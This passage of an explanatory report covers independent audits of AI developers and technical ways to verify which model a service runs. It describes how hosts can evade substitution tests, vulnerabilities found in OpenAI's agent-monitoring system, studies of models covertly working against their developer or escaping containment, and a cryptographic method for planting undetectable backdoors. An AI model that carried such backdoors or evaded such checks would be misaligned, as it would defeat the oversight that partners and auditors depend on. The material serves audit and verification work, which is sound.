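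The levels also don't show how often an audit catches a developer with unsound controls, which a partner needs to know to apply Bayes' rule. It is reasonable to expect auditors at AAL-2 to catch more than auditors at AAL-1, since they see more, but this is not a measured result. One way to judge audit quality, Brundage and colleagues suggest, is to check whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

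They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In their view, one of the first AAL-1 audits was the review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The two highest levels are still largely research projects, and AAL-4 depends on hardware checks that nobody has yet made to work at this scale.

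### Why a partner's own audit is not enough

A software firm that sells hospitals a note-writing tool built on an OpenAI model could commission an audit of itself. The auditor could check the firm's filters, its instructions to the model, and who can read patients' notes. But the firm doesn't know how OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, or whether OpenAI tested that training well, so the auditor would have to take the model's refusals on trust. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model it uses.

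Auditing the model alone is not enough either. No auditor of OpenAI would have discovered that Azure's filter rejects surgeons' notes at Imperial College Healthcare. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits of developers to be combined with assessments of particular uses. Auditing the model first saves money, because one audit can support the audits of hundreds of products built on it. It may also help the firms that make those products get insurance.

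### What certificates examine

Most partners have never seen an audit of a frontier model, but their procurement departments have collected security certificates for years. The most common in the United States is SOC 2, which is strictly speaking an accountant's report rather than a certificate. The accountant examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. For an AI developer, a SOC 2 report might show that the company promptly disables the passwords of employees who leave and that few people can open customers' prompts. This is useful evidence for the promise that a developer will not misuse its access to a partner's data, but it is almost no evidence about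 whether the model will explain how to make a poison.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certification body checks that the organisation has such a system and follows it. The standard does not set a maximum failure rate for a safety filter.

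Suppose developer A tests its self-harm filter every quarter, records that it misses 15% of dangerous messages, and has a manager review the result and formally accept the risk. Developer B's filter misses 1%, but its engineers test it when they have time and keep poor records. A could get the certificate and B could not, although a mental-health firm would be much safer with B's filter today. The certificate would still be useful, because A is more likely to notice if its filter gets worse.

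AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company, comes closest of the three to examining behaviour. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that the company and the accountants' body AICPA have announced a joint offering of SOC 2 examinations and AIUC-1 certification. It includes quarterly technical tests of agents. A partner should still ask for the test cases and the numbers of passes and failures, since agents with failure rates of 1% and 4% can both meet the threshold for a certificate.

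All three can mislead a buyer who doesn't check the scope. A company that sells five products might display a valid certificate on its website that covers only one of them. Desai, whose company Schellman sells such assessments, warns that customers may take a narrow favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Financial auditors call a similar problem the expectations gap. The public thinks an audit guarantees that there was no fraud, while auditors see their job as much more limited.

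Conventional security audits of this kind are mature and widely used, and some leading developers commission them. Checks on risks specific to AI, such as attacks on the model itself, are much less developed, according to Brundage and colleagues. A developer may therefore hold many certificates covering controls such as password security even though no auditor has examined its model's refusal training.

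### When the audited company pays

TRUSTe's privacy seal showed that a certificate can mean little when the certifier barely checks. Researchers documented a clearer case in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where a factory could often buy an environmental audit for less than it cost to do one honestly.

The High Court of Gujarat set up the system in 1996. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years, they could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for inaccurate reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about $850, and the plants that reported paying anything paid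 about $510 on average, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. Some of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not make a profit from accurate reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other plants the researchers made four changes:

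- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate that covered the cost of the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced return visits to check 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate got more money.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors put 73% of readings just below the limit, while the independent engineers found only 19% there, according to Duflo and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer report on the same experiment. Under the new system, auditors put 39% there and the engineers found 14%, so some bias probably remained.

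False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly where the plant neither chose nor paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new scheme. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

In a separate part of the experiment, the regulator increased its own inspections of some plants from about two a year to about four. The inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution at these plants did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues suggest this was because an inspection was still several steps away from any penalty.

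### How far Gujarat's lesson transfers

AI developers choose their evaluators and often pay them, and an evaluator that embarrasses one developer may lose the next contract. Gujarat's auditors had the same problem despite their degrees, certificates and compulsory rotation. A scheme that accredits AI auditors by their qualifications alone could fail in the same way.

This remedy is harder to apply to AI audits. A second engineer could visit the same chimney, usually within a week or two, and expect a similar reading if the first had been honest. But two competent AI evaluators can get different failure rates from the same filter because they choose different questions or one attacks it for longer. Paying AI auditors for accuracy would require somebody to know the right answer, or at least repeat a sample of tests on exactly the same model with the same methods and effort.

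Random assignment also works best with many interchangeable auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI for outside organisations. Those organisations specialise, so an expert on biological weapons cannot simply take over an investigation of deceptive behaviour. Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a plant, whereas a hospital that reads an unfavourable audit can only switch to another developer.

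Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. They tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, although other evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. A government that adopted central payment for AI audits but skipped the return visits might not see the same improvement.

Still, the experiment is about the best evidence there is on how to pay auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite it as a rare exception in a field with little data, and they don't yet recommend a particular alternative for AI. Insurers might pay, since they lose money if an auditor understates a risk. A regulator could run a central fund, or the industry could pay a levy. Downstream partners in high-stakes sectors could also share the bill. A $1 million audit split among 10,000 business customers would cost each of them $100.

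Other industries also limit the share of an auditor's annual fees that may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. The limit would be difficult to meet in frontier AI, because an auditor whose only clients were six developers of equal size would get about 17% of its fees from each. A nonprofit evaluator that takes no money from a developer still isn't fully independent, because it needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

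### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and deployment for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and for attempts to hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

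The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or single testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) quotes the president describing the approach as "self-policing".

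The first deadlines were set on 3 December. The Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026) reported the White House's account of a meeting with the six companies. Each company would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and would "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

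The companies may hire their auditors a month before they settle the minimum standards that the auditors would presumably use. Until then, an auditor can describe what it finds but will have trouble declaring a pass or a failure. The published summaries of the accord also don't mention self-harm or medical errors, so a hospital may learn less from these audits than a company worried about rogue agents.

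### Evaluators inside the building

Some developers have gone further than the accord requires. In September Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, with access close to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. These embedded evaluators, as the industry calls them, can follow a training run or ask an engineer why a test disappeared from a report, which someone with only API access cannot do.

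OpenAI had already tried a small external review. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to the company from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs, so partners have to rely on OpenAI's own account of them.

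Anthropic later gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article that relays a TechCrunch report. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms that Apollo published. The arrangements differ most in what the evaluators may tell the public.

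| Evaluator | Extent of the work | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Two researchers for three weeks; internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact; the evaluators could not disclose the redactions themselves |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews of biological risks | Results that Anthropic permits it to publish |
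| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers; access close to an employee's | Its own assessments; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, and METR can say whether it agrees |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

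A partner should give more weight to a favourable report from an evaluator that could have published an unfavourable one. METR's terms at Anthropic are much better in this respect than SecureBio's. Apollo's are fairly good, but Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

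Many of these evaluators also study risks that are not a partner's main worry. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Those assessments are relevant to whether an agent might escape its containment, which could hurt a partner, but they give almost no information about how often a filter in a hospital's account misses a message about suicide.

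thezvi welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible organisations, but argues that the access falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as carrying out the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. He hopes that the pilot will lead to fuller access.

Payment and other business ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work itself, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture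 may do honest work, but it would have more to lose from offending Anthropic than an evaluator with no other contract. The arrangement would not meet Brundage and colleagues' AAL-3, which requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said that working closely with independent safety organisations was a core part of its safety efforts. The dismissals are hard to judge from outside, but one of the former employees said that colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is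 right, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever access their contracts give them.

### Objections to the new arrangements

Critics point out that breaking the accord carries no penalty. In Quek's terms, the accord ties the companies' hands about as loosely as Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause development. Defenders can reply that the December deadlines at least make a breach visible, since any customer can ask in January who the external auditor is. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. Brundage and colleagues consider pressure from customers, investors and insurers a useful stopgap but doubt it will be enough, partly because some developers hardly sell to businesses.

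Desai argues that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing. Desai's company would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work, but her point is still valid.

One partial safeguard is AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations including METR and Transluce. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", like the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies, with the power to inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation. The AI companies could adopt AEF-1 at one of their regular meetings, but a body with enforcement powers would probably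 need legislation.

Other critics doubt that anyone yet knows how to do the testing well. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford and is one of Brundage's co-authors, says that moving from single models to whole systems and groups of agents adds many more sources of variation.

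This objection is serious for any audit that ends in a prediction about how a model will behave. It is weaker against the parts of an audit that check records and settings. Even without a better science of evaluation, an auditor can establish whether the filter was on, whether the company ran the tests it describes, and whether it left out the bad results. These findings are modest, but partners can currently get them only from the developer.

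The small number of evaluators is also a problem. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place permanent examiners in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, called the same arrangement the best news he had seen all week. The two views are compatible, because six researchers can discover a great deal that outsiders would have missed and still leave some areas unexamined. If they report nothing about an area, they may not have looked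 at it.

### What the law could add

Law could supply the penalty that the accord lacks, but existing rules only partly do. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers that sign must obtain independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues listed Meta among the companies that had not signed. They also found that existing regulations mostly require developers to have safety policies and set few rules for what those policies must achieve. A company with a weak policy could therefore easily pass an audit that checks only whether it followed that policy.

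California legislators introduced two bills in 2025 that addressed parts of the problem. Under SB 813, as introduced, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain a defence against some lawsuits. Under AB 1405, AI auditors would have to register with the state, and the public would have a way to report auditors' misconduct.

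The first idea gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to seek the easiest certifier. Brundage and colleagues, writing about such legal protection in general, warn that granting broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. They consider government purchasing a safer first step. A health department could refuse to buy a model unless an accredited auditor had audited it at a stated level for stated risks. A hospital group could set the same condition in its own tenders without waiting for a new law, if it had enough business to offer for a developer to agree.

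## Technical proof of what is running

An audit report describes one model, with one filter at one threshold, on the days the auditor tested it. A firm that relies on the report for its mental-health chatbot receives only text from a web address. An ordinary reply doesn't show which model wrote it, so the firm can't tell whether it is getting the system the auditor examined.

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one named to the customer, or an altered version of it. A host can save money by quantising a model (storing its weights with fewer digits) or by sending some requests to a smaller model. It may also reroute requests during a busy hour without meaning to deceive anyone. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that quantisation or further training might also change how safe a model is. If so, the failure rate measured in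 the audit no longer applies to the model the firm's users get.

### Comparing two sets of replies

A partner can't confirm which model a service is running simply by asking it the same questions as a trusted copy, meaning one whose origin the partner knows, and checking that the replies match. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even identical copies give different replies. Turning the randomness off doesn't help much. When Cai and colleagues did so for two small models and asked 100 questions, the replies from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

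Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of replies instead. Suppose a partner sends 25 prompts to the trusted copy and to the service, ten times each, and so has 250 replies from both. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then combines three averages of these counts:

$$D = \bar{k}_{\text{copy, copy}} + \bar{k}_{\text{service, service}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{copy, service}}$$

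In a hypothetical example, two replies from the copy share 12 tokens on average, as do two replies from the service, but a reply from the copy and one from the service share only 9. Then $D$ is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If the service were running the same model, all three averages would be about equal and $D$ would be close to zero.

To find out whether 6 is large, the partner can mix the replies, deal them at random into two piles, calculate $D$ for those piles, and repeat this 1,000 times. The shuffled piles show how big $D$ gets by chance. If the partner flags the service only when the real $D$ is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, it will wrongly flag an honest service about 5% of the time. A bank that ran this test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year. It could set a lower false-alarm rate, but then the test would miss more real substitutions.

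The power of a test is its chance of flagging a service that really is different. In simulations with about ten replies per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, Gao and colleagues found a median power of 77.4% for detecting watermarking, which adds a hidden pattern to a model's text, and several kinds of quantisation. The test had much less power to detect the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

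They then tried the test on real services in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so the team had trusted copies of four to compare against. It tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, where an endpoint is one model as offered by one company, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's weights. The false-alarm rate was 1%, so chance would explain less than one of the 11. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed and all of Azure's passed. One of Perplexity's Llama models differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no company saw the results before publication.

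A failed test doesn't show that a host was cheating, because a software error or an honest attempt to save memory can also change the replies. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed any technique that alters replies, so most customers of the 11 endpoints had no way to know.

The choice of prompts matters more for a partner that cares about safety controls than it did for Gao and colleagues. One of their prompt sets consisted of fragments of Wikipedia articles, which would rarely trigger a safety filter, so the host could loosen or remove the filter and the replies would look the same. A mental-health firm would need to include in its prompts some messages that the filter blocks and others that it only just lets through.

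### When only some replies come from another model

A host that expects such tests can make a substituted model much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues describe a host that sends most requests to the genuine model and a minority to a cheaper one. When 20% of the replies came from a quantised version of a large Llama model, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag a service that used only the genuine model. A host can also try to recognise test requests, such as questions from a published benchmark or the same prompt many times in a row, and send those to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one.

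Asking the model its name doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues gave several other models instructions saying they were Meta's Llama, and most of them then identified themselves as Llama.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, report a test designed for partial substitution. It needs only one reply to each prompt, so a partner can use requests that resemble its ordinary traffic. The partner runs its own copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising that model finds each word of the reply. Surprise here has an exact meaning. If the model gives a token a probability $q$, the surprise is $-\log q$, so an unlikely token scores high. The score for a whole reply is

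$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the surprise of token $t$, $H_t$ is the surprise that the model itself would expect at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is how much it would normally vary. A reply that the claimed model wrote should score near zero. A score above 3 is rare for such a reply, but more common for one that another model wrote.

This is complicated by honest hosts choosing different settings, often without documenting them. The most important setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Changing the temperature makes all the replies more surprising or all of them less surprising, whereas partial substitution produces a few odd replies among normal ones. Mei and colleagues therefore find the temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero, then count the replies that still score above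 3. In one set of tests, they flagged a service if more than 7 of its 200 replies still scored above 3.

They tried this on 26 honest endpoints serving two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. To measure power, they mixed replies from six other models into genuine ones. The results for Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests and 10% of the replies substituted, were uneven:

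| Model that wrote the substituted replies | Detected, short replies | Detected, long replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

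Across both claimed models, the test had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Replacing a model with its previous release is much harder to detect, and doubling the number of requests to 400 did not improve detection in the worst case. This gap matters to a partner worried about safety because the previous release may have older refusal training that the latest audit did not cover.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and used two to eight minutes of time on one graphics processor (GPU). The test can also flag an honest host. One endpoint openly adds its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on what the partner was promised. A hospital that had tested the model without those instructions would probably want to know about them.

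### Closed models

All of these tests need a trusted copy of the model, which the developers of closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude don't give partners. A partner that buys from an intermediary may still be able to compare the replies it gets with those from the developer's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) makes this comparison for unofficial resellers of closed models. Using Gao and colleagues' test, the researchers found that replies sold by one reseller as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. They caution that passing the test does not certify that a reseller is faithful, because the test covers only the replies sampled.

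A hospital that uses an OpenAI model through Azure could try the same comparison with OpenAI's own service. It would have to allow for the two services' different filters, which can change the replies. But the official service is no use as a reference if the hospital doubts OpenAI itself.

The hospital could also compare the service's current replies with its earlier ones, which Gao and colleagues note can serve as the reference. It could save a few hundred replies on the day it finished its acceptance test, then collect new ones each month and test whether they differ. A difference would show that something had changed, perhaps before any announcement, and the hospital would know to repeat the acceptance test. The comparison would not show whether the service was running the promised model on the first day.

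*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check which closed model a service is running, which requires the developer's cooperation. Many services now show the user a short summary of the model's reasoning next to its answer. Before the service opens, a trusted auditor secretly picks about 30% of the vocabulary for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the summaries use those words more often. To check later whether the service is running the model it claims to, the auditor needs only a summary, the name of the claimed model and the secret list.

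An invented example shows why this can work. If a 200-token summary used words from the list only by chance, about 60 of its tokens would be on the list, with a standard deviation of 6 or 7. If the add-on raises the count to 90, the summary is more than four standard deviations above chance. A summary from a different model with a different list will not be that far above chance. The real method compares the count with the normal count for each model's own summaries.

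Zhang and colleagues detected an average of 97.5% of substitutions on general questions and nearly all on mathematics and code, with a 1% false-alarm rate. But their main tests used four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the models most partners buy. When they translated the summaries into another language and back, average detection on mathematics fell to 79%. When they trained an imitator on genuine summaries, the auditor's test accepted up to 63% of its forgeries.

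A developer could also evade the method more simply, by writing the answer with a cheap model and using the promised model only for the summary. This is possible because the method verifies only the summary, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and a service may produce the two separately. To rule this out, the partner would need evidence about the machine that produced the answer.

### How hardware can vouch for software

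Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, which the owner of the machine cannot read or change. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software is running there. A partner would use it like this:

1. The host loads the model and its software into the sealed area.
2. The hardware measures what the host loaded by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly be different if even one digit of the software changed.
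3. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip.
4. The partner checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, which shows that a genuine chip made the statement.
5. The partner compares the hash with the one that the auditor published for the system it tested.

If the hashes match, the software in the sealed area is the software that the auditor examined. The host could still cheat by showing the partner a statement from one machine and answering its prompts on another. To prevent this, the sealed area creates its own encryption key, and the hardware includes the public half in the signed statement. The partner encrypts its prompts with that half, so no other machine can read them.

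*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this hardware for the audit as well. The developer sends its encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor sends its encrypted test questions and the program that runs them. The hardware then signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and publishes it in a public log. When a user later sends a prompt, the reply comes with a statement linking the prompt, the reply, the model and its audit score.

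The developer therefore doesn't see the test questions, and the auditor doesn't see the model's weights. The developer also can't show the auditor a better model than its customers get, a trick that would probably fool an auditor working at the lowest AI Assurance Level.

Schnabl and colleagues measure a model and the code that runs it. The same method should work for a safety filter if the measurement covers everything that decides whether text reaches the user. For a mental-health chatbot, that would have to include the weights of the model and the filter, the filter's threshold, any standing instructions to the model, and the code that sends each reply through the filter. If the host loads the threshold from an unmeasured settings file, it can loosen the filter without changing the measured hash.

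A partner's own changes also alter the hash. Imperial College Healthcare's custom filter settings, for example, would have had a different hash from any that an auditor had published for Azure's default. Any update by the developer, announced or not, would change the hash too. This would help a partner detect hidden changes, but someone would have to decide after every harmless bug fix whether the new version needs another audit.

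### What attestation costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which then offered ordinary processors but not the GPUs that normally run language models. They used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and quantised it to fit. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU.

The paper states that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but its price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the sealed version and $0.12 for the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The figure of 21.7 matches the price of an ordinary processor without the sealed area. Either way, most of the cost comes from running without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using GPUs with built-in protection would cost perhaps 5 times as much as normal.

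Even that estimate may be too pessimistic for everyday use. Cai and colleagues ran another 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single Nvidia H100, a GPU that has this protection. Turning the protection on reduced tokens per second by about 15% with one request at a time but only about 3% with 64 at once, so a busy service would lose little speed. The test did not cover models too large for one GPU, though, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues reported that the protection did not yet work across several GPUs. The largest models need many GPUs, so a partner that wants attestation for one of them should ask for measurements on the actual system.

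Schnabl and colleagues suggest a way to audit a large model on limited hardware. The developer can make a smaller, quantised version inside the sealed area, where the hardware signs a statement that it came from the full model. The auditor tests the smaller version and the partner uses the full one. The signed statement proves this origin, but not that the two versions behave alike. In tests of the prototype, the quantised model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge benchmark and the fuller version 58.9%, while their rates of toxic output were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. A partner with a strict limit on failures would want the auditor to test the version the partner uses.

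Cai and colleagues think the main obstacle is persuading hosts to offer attestation. Attestation could be a good costly signal in Spence's sense, because an honest host that offers it loses a few per cent of its capacity, while a host that profits from substitution would have to give up that profit.

### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. The developer first publishes a commitment $c$ to its model's weights. This is a fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, it then proves the statement

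$$\text{there are weights } w \text{ such that } \operatorname{commit}(w) = c \ \text{ and } \ f_w(x) = y$$

where $f_w$ is the model's calculation with those weights. To do this, the developer turns the calculation into a very long list of simple equations and produces a short proof that all of them hold. The partner can check the proof with ordinary software. If the developer used different weights, or changed the reply afterwards, it would have no practical way to produce a valid proof.

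The proof shows the partner that the reply came from the committed model, without revealing anything about the weights beyond what the reply itself reveals. The partner doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer can still see the partner's prompts, because it needs them to run the model, so a hospital worried about who can read its patients' notes would be better served by a sealed area.

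Producing these proofs takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model. A language model makes a new prediction for every token, so at that speed a 500-token reply would take two weeks to prove, even if the language model were no bigger than the image model. Newer methods are faster, but in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues described one newer method for checking evaluations as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach, and Cai and colleagues wrote that the overhead for large language models was substantial. The field moves quickly, so a partner should ask any vendor for the proving time on the model it intends to use, and be suspicious of a figure for a smaller one.

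A partner could also ask for fewer proofs. It could keep every reply it receives and, at the end of the month, pick some at random and ask the developer to prove that the promised model wrote them. If another model wrote 10% of the replies, a sample of 29 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, and the developer could not provide that proof for it. The developer would have to record the random numbers used to generate every reply so that it could repeat the calculation. Proving a sample would take far less computation than proving every reply, but even 29 proofs may be too many if each takes hours.

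### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash can show that two pieces of software are the same, but not that either works well. If an audited filter misses 15% of dangerous messages about self-harm, even a perfect attestation proves only that the partner is running that filter, which will still miss 15% of them. Attestation wouldn't reveal programming errors either. In Anthropic's test of its weapons filter, a programming error let flagged text through. That error would have been part of the measured software, so an attestation would have confirmed that the software was running without detecting the problem.

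The partner also needs someone to connect the hash to a description people can understand. Schnabl and colleagues want hosts to publish the software that surrounds the model, so that anyone can rebuild it and check that it produces the published hash. If a host keeps that code secret and no auditor has read it, the partner knows only that the program hasn't changed, without knowing what it does.

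Many safety controls are outside the sealed area. Account bans, usage monitoring and staff reviews depend on other computers and on people, so an attestation for the model doesn't show whether these controls still work. The software that contains an agent often runs on yet another machine. A partner might get attestations for several of these systems, but they can't show whether staff are reading the alerts.

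Attestation also replaces trust in the host with trust in the company that makes the hardware. This helps when the two are different companies and the manufacturer has nothing to gain from the substitution. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon both ran the cloud and supplied the trusted hardware, so a partner that did not trust Amazon would have gained little. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each partner can rely on the one it trusts. However, this would put the developer's weights in several places, and a flaw in any one place could leak them.

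Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks that used such flaws to break sealed areas by watching patterns in encrypted memory, sending interrupts at chosen moments, and giving the processor false information about where its memory was. Because the signed measurement also covers the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, a partner can refuse statements from firmware versions with a known weakness. Doing so requires keeping up with the research, which most small firms would rely on their cloud company to do.

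### Flaws that testing cannot find

Even if the attestation is sound and the auditor tested exactly the right model, a malicious developer might have planted a backdoor that no amount of testing would reveal. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that lets anyone who knows it change the model's behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that undetectable backdoors are possible for classifiers, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

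Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any loan application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to people the bank would have refused.

The first of their two methods uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In simplified form, the altered model checks whether the unimportant digits of an application are a valid signature for the rest. If they are, the model does what the key holder wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Triggering the flaw without the key would require forging a signature, which banks and governments already rely on being infeasible. A tester can therefore send 300,000 applications without a single failure and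 correctly conclude from the 3/p rule that the failure rate on ordinary applications is below 1 in 100,000, even though the key holder can make the model fail every time.

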